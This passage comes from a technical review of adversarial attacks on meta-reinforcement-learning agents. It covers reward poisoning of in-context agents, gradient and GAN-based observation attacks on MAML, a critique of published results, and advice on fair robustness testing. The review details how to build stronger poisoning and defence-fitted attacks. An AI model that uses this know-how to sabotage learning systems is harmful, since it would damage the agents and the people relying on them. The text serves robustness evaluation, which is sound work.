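| 1 | 63.0% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 62.9% | 25.6% |
| 10 | 62.2% | 16.2% |

With ten altered images, the meta-trained classifier did worse than a network with no meta-training, which started from random weights and reached 23.4% accuracy after adapting to clean images. The attacker could also lower accuracy on one category by altering only images of another. Taking ten adaptation steps instead of one raised accuracy somewhat, to 22.8% with ten altered images. Xu and colleagues left out tasks on which the clean classifier did poorly, so these figures are for tasks where adaptation normally works.

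An agent may be easier to poison than a classifier, because a false reading can change the agent's next action and therefore all the data it collects afterwards. Altering one of a classifier's 25 photographs leaves the other 24 unchanged.

### What the attacker needs to know

In the scoring phase, a gradient attacker needs the adapted weights $\theta'$. Goldblum and colleagues computed their perturbations on the adapted classifier. Gradients from the starting weights $\theta$ are for a different policy and may be a poor guide if adaptation has changed the agent's behaviour much. If an attack based on $\theta$ does little harm, that is little evidence that the adapted agent is robust.

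Attacking the adaptation phase is harder. The gradient of the current policy tells the attacker how to change the next action, but not how to make the adapted agent worse. For that, the attacker has to follow the effect of a reading $o$ through the update:

$$\nabla_o J(\theta') = \Big(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial o}\Big)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta')$$

The update already contains a gradient, so $\partial\theta'/\partial o$ involves second derivatives. Xu and colleagues computed these through every adaptation step. They note that an attack that omits them has little influence once MAML takes several steps.

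This calculation suits an attacker who alters stored trajectories before the update. An attacker who alters readings live doesn't yet know the rewards that the update will use to weight each action. The calculation also treats the rest of the trajectory as fixed, but in a live attack a changed action would alter it. A learned attacker avoids both problems if its training episode covers both adaptation and scoring and its reward is the negative of the victim's scoring return. If it were also rewarded for lowering the victim's returns during adaptation, it might focus on spoiling those episodes, which don't count toward the score.

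A baseline that takes less compute is to insert ordinary adversarial images into the adaptation data. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* compared this with sets of images designed jointly to mislead the learning process. The jointly designed sets did not transfer significantly better to other victim models.

A learned attacker also needs tasks to train on. If it is trained on the meta-training tasks and tested on new ones, it may fail simply because it generalises poorly, even if the agent is not robust. Training it on the test tasks gives a tighter bound on the worst case, but assumes that a real attacker could train on the same task the victim will face.

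The attacker may need access to the victim's memory too. Zhang et al. and Sun et al. proved that a strongest attack exists and needs no memory, but their proofs apply to a victim with a fixed, memoryless policy. An RL² agent chooses its action from both the reading and its hidden state $h$, so the same false reading in the same position may do great harm on step 10, when the agent is still working out the goal, and none on step 900.

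On a known task, the attacker's decision problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process if its state is the pair $(s, h)$. An attacker that sees only $s$ has to infer $h$ from past events, so it needs its own memory. If it doesn't know the task, it has to infer that too. For MAML, the state must include the trajectories collected so far, because they determine the update.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that attacks on states, actions and rewards, as well as observations, can be written as a Markov decision process for the attacker, which standard reinforcement-learning methods can then solve.

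Attacks can also start before meta-test time. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lei and Zhu, 2022) describes an attack that multiplies the rewards by a factor $\delta$ during meta-training. If the attacker scales the rewards used for adaptation, the policy gradient scales too, and the inner step becomes $\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \hat J(\theta)$. With $\delta = -1$, this step moves the agent towards lower reward. The attacker wants to produce a $\theta$ that adapts badly later, when nobody is interfering. In the four-condition test, this damage would lower the clean return rather than appear as degradation.

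### Poisoning the rewards of in-context agents

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on agents. The victim is a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which predicts the best action from the current state and a record of past states, actions and rewards. Its weights stay fixed at meta-test time, so it adapts only through the growing record.

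On a random 40% of steps in the main experiments, the attacker replaces the reward that enters the record. It sees the true reward first. The budget $B$ is a soft limit on the $L_2$ norm of the average changes across all actions (or all state-action pairs), and the attacker receives a penalty for exceeding it.

There were three environments:

- In the bandit, the agent chooses 500 times among five options with average payouts between 0 and 1. The score is the *regret*, the payout lost by not always choosing the best option. Choosing at random would cost about 167. The budget is 3.
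- Darkroom2 is a 5 × 5 grid with one goal worth 1 per step and another worth 2. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the budget is 10.
- In Miniworld, the agent sees small images of a 3D room and has to find out which of four coloured boxes earns reward. An episode lasts 250 steps, and the budget is 5.

The defence, AT-DPT, trains the agent together with 200 attackers, one per task. The attackers learn to lower the agent's true return, while the agent learns to predict the best action from the poisoned record. This training requires the best action for every training task as a label.

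| Environment | Agent | No attack | Random attack | Learned attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit (regret, lower is better) | DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| | AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Darkroom2 (return, higher is better) | DPT | 306.8 | 266.2 | 143.5 |
| | AT-DPT | 267.4 | 258.2 | 242.2 |
| Miniworld (return, higher is better) | DPT | 110.0 | 102.7 | 70.2 |
| | AT-DPT | 112.7 | 108.6 | 104.8 |

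The learned attackers in each row had trained against the same type of agent. In Darkroom2, they cut the ordinary agent's return by more than half and AT-DPT's by about a tenth. Without an attack, AT-DPT's return there was 39 points lower than the ordinary agent's. The Miniworld averages are less certain, with 95% intervals of roughly ±12 to ±24.

One attack in Darkroom2 raised the reward at the better goal from 2 to 3, a value the agent had never seen in pretraining, and the agent settled at a low-reward state instead. After another round of training, the same attack no longer worked.

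The bandit results suggest that AT-DPT's true worst case is considerably worse than 24.2. The random attack, which draws a shift for each option at the start and keeps it constant, raised AT-DPT's regret to 38.7. The learned attackers in the same comparison, including those trained against other algorithms, raised it to at most 29.8. Adversarial training gave no protection against the random attack, since the ordinary DPT did about as well. One possible reason is that AT-DPT learned to discount the implausible rewards that its own attackers tended to produce; a shift of 3 is ten times the standard deviation of an ordinary payout.

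Sasnauskas and colleagues also took the learned attackers from a training run with a different random seed, to avoid testing AT-DPT on attacks it had already seen. This is a sensible check on overfitting, but the attackers weren't specific to the agent they were tested on, so the results don't show what an attacker trained against the finished agent could do.

Separate evidence suggests that some attackers needed more training. For Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, regret under the attackers trained against it was 94 with a budget of 3 but only 65 with a budget of 5. An attacker with a budget of 5 could have used the same attack as one with a budget of 3, so the attackers with the larger budget were far from optimal.

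In a separate bandit experiment, AT-DPT trained against memoryless attackers had a regret of 23 under that kind of attack. Attackers with memory, which could use the record of past interaction, raised its regret to 88, not much below the ordinary DPT's 98. Training AT-DPT against attackers with memory lowered this to 37 but raised its regret without any attack from 14 to 21.

In all these experiments, the agent reads its state correctly and the score counts true rewards, so the losses come from wrong conclusions about the task. But the agent adapts and is scored in the same episode, and the reward poisoning continues to the end, so we can't tell from the scores whether the agent would recover after the poisoning stopped. A tester could find out by stopping the attack halfway through the episode and scoring only the second half.

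### Unfamiliar tasks

An agent can also fail on a new task even when every reading and reward is correct, because the task is unlike those in meta-training. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must find a hidden goal. After meta-training, it searches the area where the training goals were and quickly walks to any goal there. If the goal lies slightly outside that area, the robot explores badly and never learns where to go.

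The analysis uses a simplified agent that explores until an episode ends at the goal, then returns there in every later episode. If the chance that an exploratory episode ends at goal $g$ is $d(g)$, the regret is $1/d(g)$. For example, a goal that the agent reaches in one exploratory episode out of ten has a regret of 10. If meta-training has taught the agent never to visit a place, the regret for a goal there is infinite.

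*Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* points out that standard methods in robust reinforcement learning make an agent act more conservatively, whereas an agent facing unfamiliar tasks has to explore more widely. Wider exploration slows adaptation to familiar tasks, so Ajay and colleagues train several agents, each for a different amount of task shift, and use the returns at meta-test time to choose among them. They write $\varepsilon$ for the amount of shift, which is a distance between task distributions, not a perturbation budget.

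The two kinds of failure can interact. If all the training goals lay between 0 and 2, shifting the readings of a goal at 1.8 by 0.5 would make it appear at 2.3, outside the range the agent had trained on. The agent might then do much worse than we would expect from a shift of that size.

Unfamiliar tasks can also make an agent look robust. An agent that never finds the goal has almost no return to lose, so an attack will barely reduce it. To avoid this, a tester should use the same tasks in all four conditions, check that the agent can solve them without interference, and measure task shift in a separate experiment with clean readings.

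## The 2021 comparison on meta-trained agents, re-examined

*Adaptive Adversarial Training for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chen and Wang, 2021) examined whether MAML agents become more robust if they receive false observations during meta-training. Chen, Chen and Wang trained four kinds of agent and tested them with random noise and with a generative network that learns to produce harmful observations. They concluded that training against this network worked best, but their published returns support a narrower claim.

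Chen and colleagues describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first on robustness in meta-reinforcement learning. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (2018) had already combined the two subjects, but for a different purpose. Its master policy switches between one sub-policy for true readings and another for false ones, depending on how well each is doing. Zhang and colleagues remarked in 2020 that the 2018 paper did not discuss how to train a single agent robustly. Chen and colleagues wanted to do this for an agent that has to adapt to new tasks.

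### Five environments and four training methods

In each environment, the tasks differ only in their rewards. In 2D-Navigation, a point must reach a goal whose location varies by task. HalfCheetah-Dir varies the direction the runner should go, and HalfCheetah-Vel varies its target speed. The other two environments are Ant and a robot arm called Reacher.

All the agents used MAML. They differed in what they observed during meta-training:

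- The MAML agent received only true observations.
- The noise-trained agent received observations with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to every reading.
- The FGSM-trained agent received observations altered by a gradient-sign attack.
- The adGAN-trained agent received observations altered by the generative network, which Chen and colleagues call adGAN.

The noise-trained agent had 300 ordinary training steps before 200 noisy ones, because noise from the start could have stopped it from learning at all. The FGSM-trained and adGAN-trained agents were also trained with perturbations only in a later fine-tuning stage.

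In this stage, the false readings affected both the trajectories used for adaptation and those used to score the adapted agent. The earlier *Adversarial Meta-Learning* (2018) adapts a model to adversarial samples and scores it on clean ones, then does the reverse. It therefore trains separately for poisoning and evasion, whereas Chen and colleagues trained only with both phases perturbed.

### How adGAN works

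A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces fake samples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. In adGAN, the generator $G$ reads the true state $x$ and outputs a shift $G(x)$, and the victim receives $x + G(x)$. The generator's loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{GAN}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{hinge}}$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adapted agent's expected return, so minimising it makes the agent earn less.

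The term $L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}\log D(x) + \mathbb{E}\log\big(1 - D(x+G(x))\big)$ rewards the generator for readings that look real. Here $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state is genuine. The term discourages combinations that never occur in practice, such as a fast-moving leg on a motionless body.

$L_{\text{hinge}}$ penalises large shifts. The printed formula seems to have misplaced norm bars, but the intended penalty is presumably $\mathbb{E}\max(0, \lVert G(x)\rVert_2 - c)$ with $c = 0.2$. The $L_2$ length of the shift would then have a soft limit of 0.2, since exceeding it by 1 adds only 0.2 to the loss. On 2D-Navigation, the attack lowered returns by more than 30 points. If $L_{\text{adv}}$ counts raw return, breaking the limit could lower the generator's loss by far more than the penalty would raise it. Chen and colleagues do not report how large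 the shifts became, or whether they rescaled the returns or clipped the generator's output.

Chen and colleagues also do not explain how the generator gets a gradient from the return, which depends on a simulator. One could be computed with the policy-gradient formula by treating the generator and the victim as a single policy. The attacker would then account for long-term effects, as SA-RL does, but would need the victim's weights. To save computation, they calculated $L_{\text{adv}}$ only from trajectories recorded after adaptation, so the generator did not learn how to corrupt the adaptation step.

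### The reported results

Under the adGAN attack, the agents had these average returns (higher is better):

| Environment | MAML only | Noise-trained | FGSM-trained | adGAN-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D-Navigation | −50.2 | −47.8 | −54.1 | −47.7 |
| HalfCheetah-Dir | 50.3 | 24.3 | 0.03 | 53.4 |
| HalfCheetah-Vel | −30.8 | −30.9 | −31.4 | −30.2 |
| Reacher | −561 | −516 | −572 | −483 |
| Ant | −18.7 | −18.4 | −22.1 | −17.8 |

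The adGAN-trained agent came first in all five environments. If the four methods were equally good and the results independent, a method chosen in advance would do this about once in 1,000 times, so the pattern is unlikely to be pure luck. Most of the margins are small, however. The gain over plain MAML was about 14% on Reacher, 5 or 6% on 2D-Navigation, HalfCheetah-Dir and Ant, and 2% on HalfCheetah-Vel. On 2D-Navigation, the adGAN-trained agent beat the noise-trained agent by only 0.1 points.

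Chen and colleagues also tested the agents with random noise at levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and plotted the returns without tabulating them. They report that the adGAN-trained agent always beat plain MAML and almost always beat the other agents. On 2D-Navigation, however, the FGSM-trained agent had the highest return. They also report that the adGAN attack lowered returns more than random noise did.

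They attribute the noise-trained agent's erratic results to the randomness of its training noise. FGSM shifts every reading by the same amount, and they suggest that this shift was sometimes too large for the agent to learn anything useful. They add that FGSM's perturbations are rigid and tied to the current trajectory, so the resulting robustness does not carry over to new tasks. They think adGAN avoids these problems because its generator adjusts the perturbations as the agent improves.

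The suggestion that FGSM was too strong is plausible, and it would explain the return of 0.03 on HalfCheetah-Dir. If so, a smaller $\varepsilon$ might have fixed the problem. Chen and colleagues say they chose the best settings for every baseline, but they do not give FGSM's $\varepsilon$ or describe how they chose it. The results therefore do not show that training with FGSM is inferior in general.

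### Clean and attacked returns on 2D-Navigation

2D-Navigation is the only environment for which Chen and colleagues give clean returns as numbers. These make it possible to calculate the degradation:

| Training | Clean return | Attacked return | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML only | −12.18 | −50.2 | 38.0 |
| Gaussian noise | −13.37 | −47.8 | 34.4 |
| FGSM | −21.15 | −54.1 | 33.0 |
| adGAN | −12.50 | −47.7 | 35.2 |

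The adGAN-trained agent has the highest return under attack, and the FGSM-trained agent has the lowest. When the agents are ranked by how much return they lose under attack, the FGSM-trained agent looks the most robust and the adGAN-trained agent ranks third. The FGSM-trained agent lost the least because its return before the attack was already about nine points lower than the MAML agent's.

This smaller loss is no reason to prefer it. If an attacker is active in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the average return is $-12.18 - 38.0p$ for the MAML agent and $-12.50 - 35.2p$ for the adGAN-trained agent, which does better when $p$ is above about 11%. The FGSM-trained agent has the lowest average at every $p$ because it is the worst both with and without an attack.

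All four attacked returns may be too low for their order to matter much. In Finn and colleagues' original version of 2D-Navigation, the goals lie in a unit square and an episode lasts up to 100 steps. If Chen and colleagues kept these settings and the agent starts at the centre, an agent that never moved would score about −38 with a reward of minus the distance to the goal, or about −17 with minus the squared distance. Every agent scored lower than that under attack.

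### Gaps in the design

Chen and colleagues say they tested the agents with random noise, FGSM noise and adGAN noise, but they label none of their results as an FGSM test. The paper therefore compares FGSM with the other methods as a form of training but not as an attack.

Their formula for the FGSM perturbation also contains an error:

$$\Delta x = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta L_{T_i}(f_\phi)\big)$$

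The gradient is taken with respect to the parameters $\theta$, but FGSM needs the gradient with respect to the observation $x$. The two usually differ in length, since a HalfCheetah observation has 17 readings and a policy network typically has thousands of weights. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's background section differentiates by $x$. The choice of loss is harder to explain, because $L_{T_i}$ is minus the expected total reward over an episode, which is not available when the agent has to act. The attack must therefore have used some other quantity at each step. On ordinary agents, the choice of loss can determine whether a gradient attack works.

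The main test also favours the adGAN-trained agent, which had trained against the same kind of attacker. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new generator for each victim. If they reused the one that had trained alongside the adGAN-trained agent, that agent had already learned to withstand it, while the other three faced an attack designed for a different victim and might have looked more robust than they were. Either way, a fairer test would freeze each agent and train several new attackers against it.

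The perturbations also appear to differ in size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a typical $L_2$ length of 1.4 on two position readings and 4.1 on HalfCheetah's 17 readings, which are respectively 7 and 21 times adGAN's nominal limit of 0.2. The noise-trained agent may have done badly on HalfCheetah-Dir because its training noise was too large.

If adGAN kept to its limit at test time, it did more damage than random noise with a much smaller perturbation, which would be impressive. If it exceeded the limit, it may have done more damage simply because its perturbations were larger. Chen and colleagues do not explain what the noise levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 measure or which attack strength they used for the table of returns. They also present one set of plots as the random-noise results in the text but call it an experiment with adversarial attack in the caption.

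It is also unclear which phase the attacker perturbed. Chen and colleagues say they injected false states during meta-testing, which includes both adaptation and scoring. If they perturbed both, the MAML agent's 38-point loss on 2D-Navigation could come from learning the wrong goal, misreading its position on the way to the right one, or both. Separating these causes would require the four test conditions.

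The paper doesn't report the number of training seeds or test episodes, or any confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether a difference of 0.1 on 2D-Navigation or 0.6 on HalfCheetah-Vel would appear again in a second training run.

### Which conclusions survive

Chen and colleagues' first conclusion is that attacks, and even random noise, easily fool meta-trained agents. The 2D-Navigation result supports part of this. It shows that false observations can ruin a MAML agent's performance, since a fall from −12.18 to −50.2 is probably too large to be chance. Whether this happens "easily" depends on the size of the perturbation, which is unknown.

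Their second conclusion, that adGAN training preserves performance on clean observations, has numerical support on 2D-Navigation, where it cost only 0.32 points.

The third is that adGAN training gives better resistance to different attacks than the other methods. The table supports a small advantage against adGAN itself. The evidence for random noise is a set of plots with at least one exception, and there is none for gradient attacks. The comparison also can't show which kind of perturbation best tests a meta-trained agent, because the only two kinds with reported results may have had different budgets.

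### A drone study that reused the method

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks*, used Chen and colleagues' method as a baseline on a different problem, in which a simulated drone has to fly to a target without coming too close to moving obstacles. The drone observes its position relative to the target and an obstacle, and the obstacle's velocity. The study gives numerical results for a type of attack not used in the method's training. Chen and colleagues showed such results only in plots, and for random noise.

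The baseline substantially reworks the original. Its tasks differ in perturbation strength rather than in goal, so the agent learns to adapt to stronger or weaker attacks. The generator minimises a critic's value estimate, and the agent uses a first-order version of MAML, which omits the second derivatives. A revised version of the paper lists five tasks, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 5, and only 100 meta-training episodes.

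The study used two attacks. The first was PGD with 50 steps and an $L_\infty$ budget of 4.0 or 5.0, in a scene with eight obstacles. These budgets are large if they use the same units as the drone's position, since the drone's route is only about 13 units long. The second attack imitated GPS spoofing by adding a constant error of 0.05 to the drone's position. The table gives mean rewards and standard deviations.

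| Agent | PGD, $\varepsilon = 4.0$ | PGD, $\varepsilon = 5.0$ | GPS spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent (DDPG) | −52.9 ± 12.4 | −50.6 ± 9.4 | −71.2 ± 8.3 |
| NR-MDP | −89.0 ± 51.0 | −73.2 ± 20.2 | −307.1 ± 51.3 |
| PR-MDP | −74.3 ± 23.1 | −72.5 ± 22.4 | −248.0 ± 39.3 |
| SA-MDP | −55.7 ± 14.4 | −54.4 ± 13.0 | −363.1 ± 55.1 |
| Adversarial meta-learning (after Chen and colleagues) | −59.0 ± 10.2 | −59.9 ± 12.2 | −327.8 ± 60.3 |
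| Panda and colleagues' method | −49.4 ± 10.7 | −47.8 ± 8.9 | −60.1 ± 11.4 |

DDPG is a standard actor-critic algorithm. NR-MDP and PR-MDP train the agent against an adversary that interferes with its actions. SA-MDP uses the same kind of penalty as SA-PPO. Panda and colleagues' method adapts a critic to gradually stronger attacks.

The meta-learning baseline did worse than the ordinary agent under all three conditions, by 6 and 9 points under PGD and by more than 250 under spoofing. The paper's text describes the baseline more favourably than its table does. For PGD, Panda and colleagues write that the baseline slightly outperformed SA-MDP, but its mean reward was lower at both budgets. For spoofing, they write that the baseline and SA-MDP were more robust than NR-MDP and PR-MDP, but the table shows the opposite.

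Without clean returns, we can't tell whether the baseline was sensitive to attacks or simply worse at flying. The spoofing column also raises doubts about the PGD results. A constant shift of 0.05 is well within a budget of 4.0, so under the same conditions the strongest attack within that budget would lower the baseline's reward to −327.8 or below. PGD left it at −59.0. Either PGD was far from the worst case or the two tests differed in some other way, for example because the position error accumulated from step to step. Five of the six agents also scored higher at $\varepsilon = 5.0$ than at 4.0 (NR-MDP by about 16 points, the other four by 1 or 2), although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

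These results are therefore weak evidence against the original method, but they suggest that its small advantage against its own attacker may not extend to other attacks, particularly a persistent bias.

### Later tests of meta-trained agents

It is not clear whether anyone has since tested the same meta-trained agents with random noise, a gradient attack and a learned attacker. The closest studies each cover part of this comparison. Panda and colleagues used a gradient attack and a constant bias, but no learned attacker at test time. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested in-context agents with random and learned attacks, but on rewards instead of observations.

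Li and colleagues attacked the meta-training stage by scaling rewards, so their experiments don't measure how a finished agent handles false readings. But they plot three losses during training, which is a useful way to follow an attack on a learning agent. These are the loss from a run without an attack, the loss that the attacked learner calculates from its falsified rewards, and the loss that the same learner's policies incur on the true rewards. The gap between the last two shows how much the attack distorts the learner's measure of its own progress. The same comparison would work while an attacked MAML agent adapts, because a tester can record both the rewards the agent receives and the true rewards it earns.

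## How to make the comparison fair

Chen and colleagues' results are hard to interpret partly because the sizes of their perturbations are unknown. A fair comparison needs the same budget for every attack, attacks that suit the question, a score that doesn't favour weak agents, and enough independent runs to separate a real difference from chance.

### Matching the budgets

On HalfCheetah with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, uniform noise has a typical $L_2$ norm of 0.36, compared with 0.62 for a gradient-sign attack. Unclipped Gaussian noise exceeds the $L_\infty$ limit. Random-sign noise has the same $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms as the attack, so any extra damage from the attack must come from its choice of signs.

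*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) includes this control in a test that perturbs actions instead of readings. One of its PPO agents had a clean return of 3,108 on Hopper. It lost 157 points under uniform noise, 440 under random-sign noise and 1,016 under an attack guided by $Q$ values. The attack looks 6.5 times as harmful as uniform noise but only 2.3 times as harmful as random signs. (The returns have standard deviations of roughly 300 to 350, so both ratios are imprecise.)

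Random noise that changes every reading by the full budget can be larger than the attack, because PGD may stop short of the limit on some readings and a learned attacker may leave some unchanged. To keep the sizes equal, a tester can record the attack's perturbations and flip the sign of each entry at random. For an $L_2$ budget, the equivalent control is a perturbation of the same length in a random direction. If a torque is a linear function of $d$ readings, the best $L_2$ attack is $\sqrt{d}$ times as strong as a typical random direction, however unequal the weights on the readings are. With 17 readings, the factor is 4.1.

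A fair comparison also controls for how long errors persist. Suppose a learned attacker keeps the thigh reading too high for fifty steps. Random noise with signs redrawn at every step differs from this attack in both direction and persistence, so it can't show which difference caused the damage. To separate them, the tester can record the perturbations from one episode and replay them in another, which preserves their size and timing but stops them from responding to what the robot is doing. If the replay does as much harm as the live attack, the agent is mainly vulnerable to persistent errors.

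All attacks on a meta-trained agent should also act in the same phase. In Finn and colleagues' cheetah problem, adaptation takes 4,000 steps and a scoring episode takes 200, so adding noise in both phases would be a very different test from running a gradient attack only in the scoring phase. The attacks should alter the same readings, and either all or none should alter the rewards.

### Keeping the task solvable

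If the attack budget is too large, every agent fails and the test can't distinguish them. An $L_\infty$ attacker can make two states look identical if none of their readings differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, because it can report the midpoint for both. If the two states require different actions, an agent without memory can't act correctly in both. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, this applies to any two states where each normalized reading differs by at most 0.30.

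Adaptation has a similar limit. In the toy example, the agent reads a goal's position with errors of up to 0.5, so an attacker can make any two goals up to 1 apart produce the same readings. The agent then can't tell them apart, however much adaptation data it collects. An agent that works out the goal from its rewards avoids this limit as long as the rewards are accurate.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a narrow bridge. In open terrain, an agent can lose nearly all its information for a while and still recover. On the bridge, the same loss makes crossing practically impossible, even for an agent with unlimited training. A robust agent should take another route if there is one. Otherwise, the attack has to be weaker on the bridge for the agent to have anything to learn.

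They therefore define an attack $\xi$ as *$\alpha$-reward-preserving* at a state and action if

$$Q^{*}_{\xi}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^{*}_{\text{wc}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{*}_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $Q^{*}$ is the best achievable return without an attack, $Q^{*}_{\text{wc}}$ is the best achievable under the strongest permitted attack, and $Q^{*}_{\xi}$ is the best achievable by an agent that has adapted to $\xi$. If $Q^{*}$ is 1,000, $Q^{*}_{\text{wc}}$ is 200 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, an agent that has adapted to $\xi$ must still be able to achieve a return of at least 680.

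Nobody can compute these optimal values for a robot, so Schott and colleagues train a critic to predict a reference agent's return for each attack size, and use it to choose the size in each state. This is useful for training but less suitable for comparing agents, because a critic trained separately on each agent would give each one a different budget.

A simpler check is to look for one agent that still does well at the chosen $\varepsilon$ against attackers trained specifically against it. HalfCheetah passes at 0.15, where the best agent in the study by Andam and colleagues kept a return of 4,802 out of 4,983 under their strongest attack. Hopper at 0.075 is less clear because the best of the eight agents kept only 1,487. Either $\varepsilon$ is too large for any agent to do well, or the training methods aren't good enough yet.

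The test should also cover a range of attack budgets. Schott and colleagues fine-tuned HalfCheetah agents against attacks with a constant budget and found that each agent was robust mainly at the budget it had trained on, so a test at only that budget would overstate its robustness. Agents trained with reward-preserving attacks, with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7, did well over a wider range. The experiment used three training seeds and 20 episodes per evaluation, so the exact ranking of the agents is uncertain.

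### Which attack answers which question

The choice of attack depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | Attack | Access needed | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much return will ordinary sensor errors cost? | Random noise with the size and persistence of the real sensor's errors | The agent's readings | Only the test episodes |
| Is the agent easy to break? | FGSM, then PGD with restarts | The weights of the policy in use, which for MAML's scoring phase means the adapted ones | One gradient per step for FGSM, ten to several hundred for PGD |
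| How low can an attacker push the return? | Learned attackers trained against this agent, plus the best gradient attack | Many runs of the agent in its environment, and for Robust Sarsa and PA-AD also its weights | Often millions of steps per attacker |

Random noise can imitate a sensor or serve as a control for an attack, but one noise test can rarely do both. Noise used as a control should match the attack, while noise that imitates a sensor should follow the sensor's data sheet, even if the sensor's errors are far smaller than $\varepsilon$.

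*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing classifiers, advises against relying on FGSM alone, because its inventors proposed it to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not as a strong attack. It also warns against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, a weakness of Chen and colleagues' main test.

A single learned attacker takes less compute than one might expect from the totals. The sweep by Andam and colleagues used about 0.4 CPU-hours per Robust Sarsa attacker, 0.5 per SA-RL attacker and 0.7 per PA-AD attacker. Thirty SA-RL attackers for one small network would take about 14 CPU-hours. It makes sense to divide them between two training algorithms, because Nakanishi and colleagues found that the choice between PPO and SAC could change the verdict on an agent.

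Attackers that interfere with adaptation need more training, so a training length copied from studies of ordinary agents is probably too short. If one attacker episode has 4,000 adaptation steps and 200 scoring steps, then 2 million steps contain only about 476 episodes, compared with 2,000 ordinary HalfCheetah episodes. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the scoring return, it also gets no feedback until adaptation is over.

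### Fitting the attack to the defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, apart from secrets that are easy to replace, such as fresh random numbers. It calls testing with attacks that ignore the defence "necessary but not sufficient".

An attack can be fitted to the defence it faces. For example, one defence in the RoAd-RL library of Mohan and colleagues averages the last three readings. If the attacker adds or subtracts $\varepsilon$ at each step, with signs unrelated from step to step, the error in the average is typically only $0.58\varepsilon$. An attacker who keeps each sign for three steps can shift the average by the full $\varepsilon$.

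Suppose an agent rounds every reading to 4 bits, or 16 levels. For readings between −1 and 1, the levels are 0.133 apart. A tiny change in a reading usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM does nothing. But if readings are spread evenly between the levels, a shift of 0.05 changes the rounded value by 0.133 about 38% of the time, so the average shift is still 0.05. The standard remedy is to round when running the network forward but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient.

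The third adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A single gradient then depends partly on that noise, so the attacker should average gradients over many draws. The tester can also fix the noise at one value. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.

A learned attacker trained with the defence switched on needs no such adjustments, but it should receive recent readings if the defence uses them.

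*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes what can happen without such tests to Sabre, a classifier defence that stopped working after a correction to one line of its code. Sabre's developers replied that they had left attacks designed against their defence to future work, and that gradient-free attacks and random noise were outside their threat model. But a threat model should limit what the attacker can change and know, not which algorithms it can run, since an attacker who can compute gradients can also generate random noise.

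### Signs that an attack has failed

If a learned attacker does less harm than random-sign noise with the same budget, it has not trained properly. It could have produced random signs itself, so the best possible attacker does at least as much harm. The same reasoning applies to a constant offset, which an attacker can easily copy. The learned attackers in the bandit experiments on AT-DPT failed this check.

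An agent's return should not rise as the attack budget grows, but it did for most agents in Panda and colleagues' PGD test. A small rise may be due to chance. If the rise is bigger than that, the tester should retune the attack at the larger budget and, until that is done, use the strongest attack found at a smaller budget.

An attack may also have stopped too early. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests doubling the number of PGD iterations and checking that the result stays the same. For a learned attacker, the tester can double the training steps. The tester can also search over settings, as Andam and colleagues did when they tried SA-RL learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.005. If the strongest attacker uses a value at the edge of the range, the tester should widen the range.

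It also helps to run every attack on an agent that is known to be fragile. An ordinary PPO agent on HalfCheetah is a good choice, because published attackers have pushed one's score below zero. For an attack on adaptation, the tester could build an agent that takes its goal from only one reading. If the attack can't mislead that agent, its failure against a better one isn't evidence that the better one is robust.

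These checks can't prove that an attack is strong. The 2019 guide says that its checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some useless defences would probably pass every item.

### Choosing a score

Let $C$ be an agent's clean return and $A$ its attacked return. The common scores answer different questions, and each can mislead.

| Score | What it measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
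| Attacked return, $A$ | How well the agent does under attack | Attacks are rare, or tasks have different reward scales |
| Degradation, $C - A$ | How much the attack costs this agent | The agent was weak to begin with |
| Normalized return, $A/C$ | The share of its return that the agent keeps | $C$ is negative or close to zero, or the agent was weak |
| Area under the return-$\varepsilon$ curve | Average return over a range of budgets | The return collapses at one budget, or the range is arbitrary |
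| Tail average | Return in the worst few per cent of episodes | There are too few episodes |
| Minimum across attackers | The tightest bound found on the worst case | The estimates are noisy, or some agents faced more attackers |

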